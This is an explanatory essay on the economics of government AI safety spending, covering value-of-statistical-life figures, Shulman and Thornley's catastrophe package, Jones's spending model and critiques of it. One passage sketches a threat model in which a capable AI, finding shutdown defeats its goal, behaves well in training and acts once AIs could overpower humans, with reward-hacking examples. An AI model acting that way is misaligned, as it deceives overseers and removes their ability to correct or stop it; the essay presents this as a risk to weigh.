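# Why governments spend far less on AI safety than cost-benefit analysis appears to justify

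## What does it mean for cost-benefit analysis to justify spending on AI safety?

Cost-benefit analysis compares the money value of a measure's benefits with its costs to judge whether it is worth doing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), applies this method to the danger that advanced artificial intelligence might kill a large part of humanity. Most of its scenarios support spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing that danger, or about $300 billion for the United States. For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI systems, according to the budget tracker Federal Budget IQ.

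Comparing the two numbers takes some care because the first is a judgement about what reducing the risk is worth, and the second is one office's budget.

### The value of a statistical life

Few people could name a sum they would accept in exchange for certain death, so economists ask about small risks instead. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of a measure that lowers the risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average, the measure would prevent one death, though nobody could say whose. If the average person would pay $100 for it, the whole group would pay $100 × 100,000 = $10 million. That sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value governments give to preventing one expected death. EPA has proposed dropping the term because it sounds like the amount someone would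 pay to save a particular person, which VSL does not measure.

The $100 comes from two kinds of study. Wage studies compare the pay of jobs that differ in danger. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take on an added 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed, the implied value is again $10 million. Surveys ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death. EPA's standing estimate rests on 26 studies, 21 of wages and five surveys. Early estimates varied widely, and EPA's first guidance, in 1983, gave a range from $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars.

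Current American values of a statistical life are somewhat above the round $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises it with prices and real incomes. EPA's central estimate is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) gave the recent EPA figure as about $11.7 million.

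British officials use the term "value of a prevented fatality" (VPF). The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual departments must follow when they propose significant spending, describes it as the value of a small change in the probability of losing a statistical life. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts the average cost of a road death in Great Britain at £2,411,659 in 2023 prices. The Health and Safety Executive's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a death at work at £2.264 million in 2025 prices, of which £1.694 million is the human cost and the rest covers things like lost production.

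At recent exchange rates, the British values are between a fifth and a quarter of the $14.2 million, so the same cut in risk has a correspondingly smaller benefit per person in a British calculation. Part of the gap probably comes from method, since the American estimate relies on wage studies and the British one uses surveys. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* pointed out that the British willingness-to-pay method had not changed since 1997.

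These values are also currently in dispute. WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reported that EPA will no longer put a money value on the harm that fine particles and ozone do to health, a change the agency wrote into a January 2026 rule on power plant turbines. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency reasoned that comparing the cost of controls with monetized health benefits conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The change concerns two pollutants, and EPA's general page, updated eleven days after the rule, still recommends the $7.4 million, so Fortune overstated the change when it described the new value of a life as zero.

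Economists objected. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that regulatory analysis has always had to deal with uncertainty and that the VSL remains the best way to value prevented deaths. Estimates of AI risk are much more uncertain than estimates of what soot does to lungs, so anyone who accepts EPA's reason for not putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing soot has a stronger reason not to do so for AI safety. The UK government's guidance takes the opposite view, that leaving the value out of an appraisal would in effect treat human safety as worth nothing.

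### From one person's risk to a country's

About 340 million people live in the United States, so a measure that cut each person's risk of death by one in a million would prevent 340 expected deaths. If preventing each death is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth $3.4 billion, or $10 per person. With the Department of Transportation's higher value per death, it is worth $4.8 billion. The calculation doesn't depend on where the risk comes from, so the same method can cover seat belts, arsenic in drinking water and AI.

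A road programme that prevents 340 expected deaths will prevent close to 340 deaths, and statisticians can check afterwards. A tiny cut in the probability of a catastrophe can prevent the same expected number, but it will almost certainly prevent none, with a very small chance of preventing hundreds of millions. The standard method gives both the same value because each person's risk falls by the same amount. Some people think a society should pay extra to avoid losing everyone at once, while others think a benefit that nobody will ever observe deserves a discount. The value of a statistical life (VSL) includes neither adjustment.

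A reduction in the probability of a catastrophe also has to be converted into a reduction in each person's risk of death. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter by Shulman and Thornley that argues for more spending without appealing to future generations, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. With a world population of up to nine billion, a person's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9. If the chance were exactly 5/9, a programme would have to lower the probability of the catastrophe by about 1.8 in a million to lower every American's risk of death by one in a million.

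Multiplying by the VSL works only for small reductions in risk. EPA's regulations typically lower a person's annual risk by at most 1 in 1,000, and the VSL is an estimate of what people will pay for changes of about that size. Applied to a 10% risk, it implies that the average person would pay $1 million to eliminate it, which most people do not have. The method is therefore suitable for a programme that lowers a risk by a few millionths, but valuing the removal of an entire large risk requires a model of what people can afford.

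National calculations also leave out some benefits, which lowers the estimate. The UK government counts a proposal's value to UK residents, and the $3.4 billion above counts only Americans, although a catastrophe of this kind would kill people everywhere. EPA notes that people are often willing to pay more when a measure protects others as well as themselves, but it has not yet settled how to include this.

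### The ceiling, the optimum and the cost of a programme

The $3.4 billion is the most a country should spend on a one-in-a-million cut in risk. A country that spent the full amount would be no better off than if it had done nothing. If a programme could deliver the same cut for $50 million, paying more would be waste.

Optimal spending is the level at which the last dollar produces exactly one dollar of benefit, and it is always below the ceiling. To see how far below it can be, suppose the first billion dollars lowers every American's risk by one in a million, and each further billion lowers it by half as much as the one before.

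| Total spending | Cut bought by the last billion (per million) | Value of that cut | Value of all cuts so far | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 | $3.40 billion | $3.40 billion | $2.40 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.5 | $1.70 billion | $5.10 billion | $3.10 billion |
| $3 billion | 0.25 | $0.85 billion | $5.95 billion | $2.95 billion |
| $6 billion | 0.031 | $0.11 billion | $6.69 billion | $0.69 billion |
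| $7 billion | 0.016 | $0.05 billion | $6.75 billion | −$0.25 billion |

If the country increases spending a billion dollars at a time, it should stop at $2 billion, because the third billion buys only $850 million of safety. Yet a $6 billion programme still passes a benefit-cost test in EPA's sense, because total benefits exceed total costs and the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose. Much of the confusion about AI safety budgets comes from the word "justifies", which correctly describes the $6 billion programme in that sense even though it would produce $2.4 billion less net benefit than stopping at $2 billion.

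A programme's cost depends on its salaries, computers and buildings. A testing team of fifty engineers costs the same however valuable it is to reduce the risk they work on. So a budget far below the ceiling on justified spending is evidence of underspending only if more money could buy something whose benefits exceed its cost. A programme that passes this test comfortably can still lose to a hospital or flood barrier that returns more per pound. The UK government, for example, defines value for money as getting the most social value from a limited budget.

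Often nobody knows how much a programme will lower a risk, but analysts can calculate how much it would have to achieve to be worth its cost. Little and MacLennan (2026), in *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1*, do this for a £10,000 grant for a safer way for ships' pilots to climb between moving vessels. Valuing a prevented workplace death at £2.42 million and a prevented non-fatal injury at £13,301, they find that the grant would need to prevent about 0.004 deaths or 0.75 injuries to break even. They think this is plausible because British data showed around 400 incidents in 96,000 pilot transfers in 2022, and a few pilots die each year worldwide.

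By the same calculation, a hypothetical $100 million AI safety programme would break even if it prevented ten expected deaths, or cut each American's risk of death by 1 in 34 million. That reduction looks trivially small, but its size is not evidence that the programme would achieve it. Analysts can use incident counts to judge measures for pilot ladders, but there are no such counts for a catastrophe that has never happened.

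Little and MacLennan use four conditions from the consultancy Oxford Policy Management to judge when money values are appropriate: the decision requires weighing social costs against benefits, analysts can credibly quantify and value the outcomes, they have the capacity to do it well, and the exercise is ethically defensible and responsive to the people it affects. Spending on AI safety plainly meets the first condition. Most of the argument is about the second. Little and MacLennan also warn that money values can give a misleading impression of certainty where evidence is thin and causal pathways are long, as they are with AI.

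UK officials cannot easily put a money value on how much any one defence project helps keep the peace, so they typically fix the objective and compare the costs of reaching it. A government that regards dangerous AI as a matter of national security could do the same for AI safety, without calculating a ceiling on spending.

### Which catastrophes, and which spending

Two kinds of disaster dominate the calculations. In the first, people misuse an AI system, for instance to help design a pathogen that spreads easily and kills most of those it infects. Shulman and Thornley count engineered pandemics separately from AI disasters, so a pathogen designed with AI help falls partly into both categories. They mention the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which tried to use biological agents to kill on a large scale but lacked the technology and expertise. A capable AI system might supply that expertise.

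In the second, people lose control of the system itself. Developers train AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system to score higher. Writing a rule that captures what the developers want is hard. Shulman and Thornley cite a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage but kept heading right when researchers moved the coin. These mistakes did no harm, because people could switch the system off or change the rule. The fear is that a system as capable as humans at most tasks would work out that being switched off defeats its goal, whatever the goal is. It would then have reason to behave well in training and to act on the goal only once AI systems were collectively strong enough to defeat any human response.

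Either disaster could kill far fewer than five billion people, which is Shulman and Thornley's threshold. A catastrophe that killed a hundred million would still belong in a cost-benefit analysis, with a smaller fraction in place of 5/9.

AI safety spending here means public money for testing advanced AI for dangerous abilities, making it reliably controllable, and setting safety standards. It excludes subsidies for chip factories, computing centres for university researchers and schemes to get small firms using AI, even if ministers mention safety when announcing them. It also excludes biodefence, because governments were paying for vaccines long before AI could help design a virus, although a vaccine stockpile might save as many people from an engineered pathogen as any test of an AI model. Companies' own safety work doesn't count either, though it affects how much public money is needed.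 Some budget lines are hard to classify, especially research on measuring how well AI systems perform, because the same experiment can be used for both safety testing and marketing.

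## What does a standard government calculation say about preventing catastrophes?

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and be worth at least $646 billion. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, so they were hardly neutral. But for their main estimate, they mostly chose inputs that weaken the case for the programme.

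### From a century's risk to a dollar value

The risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), who put the chance of disaster over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. These are one person's judgements, and other published estimates differ. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. A constant risk of about 1.85% a decade gives the same 17% over a century.

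Ord's figures for AI and pandemics only loosely fit the threshold of five billion deaths, because they are chances of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic could kill five billion people and still leave survivors who recover, so 3% is probably too low for this purpose. The 10% figure for AI may be too high, because it includes takeovers that leave most people alive but permanently powerless. Shulman and Thornley also treat every full-scale nuclear war as a global catastrophe, though Shulman thinks mass famine after such a war is less likely than the research they cite suggests.

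On these figures an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Surprisingly, that 1% never enters the benefit calculation. The benefit depends only on how far the programme lowers the risk, and they assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points (0.1pp) over the decade, for instance from 1.85% to 1.75%. The rest is arithmetic:

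1. An American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe is at least 5/9, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055pp.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents at least 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per death, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years means dividing by 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97, which leaves $646 billion.

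Governments discount future benefits because people prefer benefits sooner and because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere. Seven percent was the higher of the two rates that the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to use. Shulman and Thornley also count the whole cost on the first day and the whole benefit at the end of the tenth year, though no real programme would work that way.

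They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. The benefit is now about twelve times the earlier figure, and the larger cut alone accounts for a factor of five. It works out to about $24,000 per American, and it is fair to doubt that people would pay that much for half a percentage point off a risk they rarely think about. The programme would cost each of them about $1,200 over ten years.

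Health economists often value years of life instead of lives. A common American benchmark is $50,000 for a year in full health, a figure that Shulman and Thornley say nobody has updated for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s. At $100,000 a year, which they consider the minimum for an updated figure, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $412 billion and the package barely passes. At $50,000, the reduction would be worth half as much and the package as a whole would fail, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

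### The AI share of the package

Most of the money would go to pandemics. The calculation starts with the $88.2 billion over five years that the Biden administration requested for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, doubled to cover ten years. It adds $122 billion for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would search American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, and about $1 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention. It also includes up to $10 billion for measures against nuclear war and up to another $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is $319.6 billion, rounded up to $400 billion.

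So AI would get about 3% of the money, although on Ord's figures it makes up more than half of the risk. The $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, would pay for research on getting powerful AI systems to do what people intend and on what happens inside those systems, as well as work on rules and institutions. Shulman and Thornley say this "might cost up to" $10 billion but don't give a breakdown.

Under these cautious assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. Spending $10 billion would therefore break even if it achieved about a sixty-fifth of that cut, or 0.0015 percentage points (1.5 in 100,000). That would prevent about 2,800 expected American deaths at a cost of $30 per American.

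The same division gives very different results for each part of the package. The last column compares the break-even cut with the risk over one decade, based on Ord's figure for the century.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Risk this decade | Break-even cut | Share of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 0.30% | 46 in 100,000 | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.3% |
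| AI | $10 billion | 1.05% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.15% |

The pandemic money has to remove about a seventh of the danger it targets, and the AI money about one part in 700. Shulman and Thornley also argue that the pandemic spending pays for itself even if we count only outbreaks the size of COVID-19. But we can learn very little about the AI spending from a benefit-cost ratio for the whole package, because either could pass while the other failed.

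The AI result depends on Ord's 10% estimate. Someone who thinks the danger from AI this decade is a hundred times smaller than that implies, about 1 in 10,000, would have to believe that $10 billion could remove 15% of it to justify the spending, and could reasonably doubt that.

The spending is harder to justify for a smaller country. Britain has about 69 million people, and its officials value a prevented road death at roughly $3 million, so cutting the risk by 0.1pp is worth about $60 billion to Britain under the same discounting. The full package would cost more than six times that. Counting only British lives, even the $10 billion for AI would have to cut the risk by about 17 in 100,000 to be worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share such costs. They give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1pp, which is too expensive for the United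 States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

### Why future generations stay out of the sum

The chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection about the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, but its argument deliberately does not rely on that view. Some of the Americans whom the programme would save in 2035 were not yet born in 2025, so Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefit to those who were. These people would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, which is still more than the programme costs.

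An older approach counts everyone who might ever live. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) reasoned that preventing extinction preserves the value of all future human lives, so reducing even a very small risk of it may be worth a lot. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of stopping extinction-level asteroids. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by economists at a Taiwanese university, uses the same approach. Its main version covers a horizon on the scale of a million years and does not discount the future.

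Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on longtermism for two reasons. Many people do not accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And anyone who does accept it can justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that followed this reasoning might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields, build sealed underground colonies to repopulate the Earth, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund them, and voters would vote it out of office. They also criticize Matheny for valuing a measure on longtermist assumptions but judging it against thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because this combination would approve far more spending than most citizens would accept.

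They admit that the objection about sacrifice applies to one version of longtermism. But a government could give future people some weight and still limit what it asks of today's taxpayers. They propose setting that limit by what citizens are willing to pay. If Americans would give $5 a year each to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation. The $517 billion figure is more useful in a budget negotiation because even an official who gives no weight to future generations can accept it.

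### One world in a thousand

The value of a statistical life and the discount rate come from government guidance, but the 0.1pp cut in risk is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They say that a full defence of it would need more detail than a chapter can hold. Instead, they ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ wherever we are uncertain. If the evidence gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning an election, for example, that candidate wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they call "a low bar".

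The thought experiment illustrates the claim but gives no evidence for it. Anyone who doubts that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1pp will doubt, for the same reasons, that it would save one world in a thousand. It is more useful to compare that one world with the 18 or 19 in every thousand that, by their figures, would otherwise suffer a catastrophe this decade. Saving one of them for $400 billion seems plausible to me, though nobody has shown that the programme would do it. To cut the risk by 0.5pp, it would have to save five, more than a quarter of the total, although the danger comes partly from governments, companies and laboratories that American spending may not reach. Some of the proposed measures, such as reviving an arms treaty with Russia, depend more on other governments' consent than on money, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would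 achieve.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner ran into the same difficulty in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He divided what a government spends each year on preventing a catastrophe by the loss it would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. If the real probability is much higher, the government should spend more. For example, a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion, at $2 million a life. The $4 million a year then spent on asteroid defence was about right only if the yearly chance of a strike was about 1 in 800 million, but the actual estimate was about 1 in 250,000. Posner left out superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades of scientific advance away.

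In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) pointed out that the method ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk. If no available measure lowers a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the outcome, and if a risk is very easy to remove, a small sum is enough. Shulman and Thornley's calculation is better on this point because it includes the effect of the spending. Their figure for that effect is a guess, but readers can see it and replace it.

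With cautious inputs, the package must reduce the risk by 0.062 percentage points to break even, so it costs more than it is worth if the true reduction is half the assumed figure. With the department's main value of $11.8 million for a statistical life and a 3% discount rate, it breaks even at about 0.025 percentage points, so the assumed reduction could be four times too high and the package would still break even.

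Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth its cost on its own. One reason is that paying to avert the first leaves people with less to spend on the next. Spending $400 billion over ten years would take a little over 0.1% of American GDP a year, so that effect should be small. Overlap between measures probably matters more. Shulman and Thornley give the example of two measures against engineered pathogens, each of which would cut a 1% risk by half a percentage point on its own. Whichever comes second cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved it.

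The chapter estimates that the whole package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, but it doesn't divide that reduction among the three dangers, so it gives no figure for the AI work. A reader could accept every figure in the chapter and credit the entire reduction to vaccines and wastewater monitoring, in which case the calculation would not support spending $10 billion on AI. Crediting the AI work with one sixty-fifth of the reduction would be enough to justify that spending.

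## How much should a country spend if more money helps less and less?

Shulman and Thornley valued one package of fixed size. A government setting a budget also has to choose the size, and each extra billion will probably buy less safety than the one before. Jones built a small model of that choice. With his central inputs, the best amount to spend on AI risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That figure rests partly on a mismatch of units, but the model is still useful for seeing which assumptions drive the answer.

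### The pandemic as a benchmark

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and Jones puts the death rate at about 0.3%. People stayed at home, businesses closed, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the chance of a catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

He doesn't rely on this comparison for long, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used an early mortality estimate of 0.44% and found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths.

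Another weakness of the comparison is that the 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the country's precautions. The country spent the 4% to prevent the additional deaths that would have occurred without them, and nobody observed how many there would have been. People who stayed at home also protected themselves more than they protected anyone else, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would protect every country, including those that paid nothing. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) therefore doubts that past American spending to save some American lives shows what Americans would pay to save everyone.

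A simpler argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and American GDP per person is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is the most a country should spend on measures certain to remove the whole risk, and no such measures exist. The model is meant to account for measures that only partly work.

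### The last dollar

In the model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, which Jones sets at ten years, a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Spending more on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe but leaves less to consume in the meantime. The person counts only their own life and gives no weight to future generations.

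Jones writes the condition for optimal spending, at which the last dollar buys exactly a dollar of benefit, as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, and the three terms on the right are:

- η, the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ, the risk that remains at that level of spending.
- v, the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With $10 million for a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, v is about 180.

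Jones guesses that η is at least 0.01. At that value, spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He takes a 1% risk as a reasonable benchmark, which makes the best share of GDP to spend about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The 1% risk and the 0.01 effectiveness of spending are both guesses. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones assumed that spending was ten times as effective and the risk ten times smaller, which gave the same 1.8% (0.1 × 0.1% × 180). Using the smaller number for each, 0.01 and 0.1%, gives 0.18%.

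### A curve for the risk

The condition holds at the best level of spending, but it can't identify that level unless we know how the risk responds to money. Jones assumes a curve with three parameters:

- The initial risk, δ₀, is the chance of catastrophe if nobody spends anything on safety. His baseline is 1%.
- The removable share, φ, is the part of that risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. His baseline is one half, so the risk can never fall below 0.5%.
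- The effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety. His baseline is again one half.

In symbols, δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−as), where a = −T × ln(1 − ξ) and T is the number of years in the period. At baseline, a is 6.93. Because of the exponential form, each further year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. The first year's worth lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second to 0.625% and the third to about 0.56%.

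Jones makes two final adjustments. First, he assumes the danger arrives in ten years, when a 40-year-old who now has 40 years to live will have 30 left, so he lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounting that by 1% a year leaves a value of roughly 120 years of consumption. Second, he assumes that each additional dollar someone gives up hurts more than the one before. After someone gives up 15.8% of their consumption, losing another dollar hurts about 40% more than losing the first one did.

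The best share then solves e^(as) = a × φδ₀ × 120 × (1 − s)². At s = 0.158, both sides are about 3.0. The table shows how the best share changes when Jones changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
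| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people, equal in number to those alive now, also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5% if money is more effective, and to 7.2% if it is less effective. This fits Parson's point about risks that are very easy or impossible to remove. An argument that safety spending works well therefore doesn't necessarily justify a bigger budget.

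Jones is unsure of nearly all these inputs, so he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the effectiveness parameter from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

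According to a newspaper column, reprinted by DT Next as *Future-proofing*, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in "almost every scenario". That is true of the table, where only one input changes at a time, but spending that much was not justified in about a third of the random runs.

The 8.1% is also not a recommended budget, because it averages the best shares from runs that each treat the risk and the effectiveness of spending as known. A real government has to choose one share without knowing either, and the best choice under that uncertainty may differ from the average.

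### When the best amount is zero

A country should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model, the first dollar buys a × φδ₀ × 120 dollars' worth. Jones simplifies this by replacing a with ξ × T, which gives his condition for zero spending:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys three dollars' worth of safety and spending is worthwhile.

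WTP is proportional to the initial risk, so the left side falls to 1 if the risk is a third as large. At baseline effectiveness, the best amount to spend is therefore zero if the decade's risk is below about 0.33%. The simplification slightly understates how well money works in the model, and without it the threshold is 0.24%. Both thresholds are close to 0.3%, the Covid-19 death rate. At a risk of 0.3%, the best amount in the unsimplified model is 2.7% of GDP, less than the 4% the country gave up in the pandemic.

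Lower effectiveness has the same result, even under assumptions that are not extreme. If only 10% of the risk were removable, or if spending a year's GDP removed only 10% of the removable risk, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

### A year on one side, a decade on the other

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at the full $10 million a life. The spending therefore costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth, although the model is supposed to find the amount with the largest net benefit.

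It also exceeds Jones's own ceiling. He calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over ten years. A budget more than double that can't be the best one.

The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, which gives the 120. But he measures safety spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period, so one year's GDP counts as a tenth of a unit. Ten years of spending therefore lower the risk, while the person pays for only one of them. If both the value of life and the spending are measured in decades, the 120 becomes 12.

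Dividing the value of life by ten changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten. The best shares in the table's first two rows therefore apply to risks ten times higher than those listed, so the best share is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. The risk below which the best amount to spend is zero rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best amount is zero because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

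The correction changes the results of the random runs even more. With Jones's ranges, some spending would be worthwhile in roughly 15% of runs, compared with the 67% he reports. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, that share rises to about half.

The corrected model can still justify very large budgets, but only at a much higher level of risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Treating those figures as the risk over the next decade gives a budget of 8% to 16% of GDP. With Ord's estimate, which works out to about 1% a decade, the model gives a budget of zero.

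The lower bound also shrinks if the spending continues for ten years. The 1.8% of one year's GDP is then spread over the whole decade, or 0.18% a year. For the United States, that is about $55 billion a year, still a very large sum for AI safety.

### An effectiveness that nobody has measured

A 1% risk justifies spending $55 billion a year under the rough formula and nothing under the curve. Both use the same value of life, but they differ in how effective the first dollars are. Under the rough formula, spending 1% more always lowers the risk by at least 0.01%, however little the country already spends. When spending is close to zero, 1% more is a tiny sum, so the first dollars must be extraordinarily effective. On the curve, the first billion is only slightly more effective than the hundredth.

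Nobody has measured either relationship. Jones says only that the 0.01 "seems plausible", and he chose one half for the effectiveness parameter without citing any evidence. He defines that parameter by what would happen if a country spent its whole GDP for a year, about $31 trillion, on reducing the risk. No country will do this, and the result would tell us little about whether to spend $10 million or $1 billion.

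The baseline curve gives rather pessimistic results for small budgets. The first billion dollars would cut the risk by about 1 in 9 million, preventing 38 expected American deaths, which is worth $380 million. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would cut the risk by about 1.1 in a million, but under their cautious assumptions it needs to cut it by 15 in a million to break even.

There are good reasons to draw the curve differently. The first billion might pay for the obvious tests and the best researchers, and be worth far more than the thousandth. In that case the curve should start much more steeply, and some spending would be worthwhile even at a low risk. Or safety research might achieve little until it solves some central problem, or until governments can enforce what it recommends. Then the curve should start flat, and a small budget would be wasted even if a large one would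 be worthwhile. Jones's curve allows for neither possibility, because on it the first dollar always does the most good, but never dramatically more than the next.

The model shows how much depends on the effectiveness of mitigation spending, but the evidence on that needs separate treatment. Jones ends his July 2025 slides with a list of questions, including what evidence exists on this.

### Lashkari's objections

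Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) meeting. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questioned nearly every part of it, though he called it an "admirably bold paper" and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

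He put two question marks above the 0.01. With a 1% risk and a $10 million life, the rough formula reduces to the effectiveness multiplied by $100,000 per person, so the result depends entirely on this guess. He also wrote the baseline result as 16% of $86,000, which is a single year's payment. The model's arithmetic works for a single payment only if that payment reduces the risk as much as Jones assumes ten would. Neither Lashkari nor Chevalier mentions the mismatch.

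Lashkari finds the comparison with Covid-19 thought-provoking but loose, because Covid killed identifiable people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests comparing AI with climate change instead, since its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete. He puts current American spending on climate mitigation and prevention at about 0.6% to 1.2%, apparently of GDP. That range is close to Jones's 1%, but like the 4% figure, it doesn't show whether the amount is right.

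He also asks about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power, or people losing the chance to develop themselves through work. The value of a statistical life can't measure these harms. Including them would raise the estimated benefit of safety spending if that spending also reduced them.

Lashkari's most important objection is probably that Jones treats safety spending and the pace of AI development as separate choices, when most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. If the effective measures are longer testing and slower releases, much of what a country gives up is earlier access to AI's benefits, which doesn't appear in any budget. He adds that AI investment was about 1% of American GDP, so spending the same share on safety would have matched the whole industry's investment.

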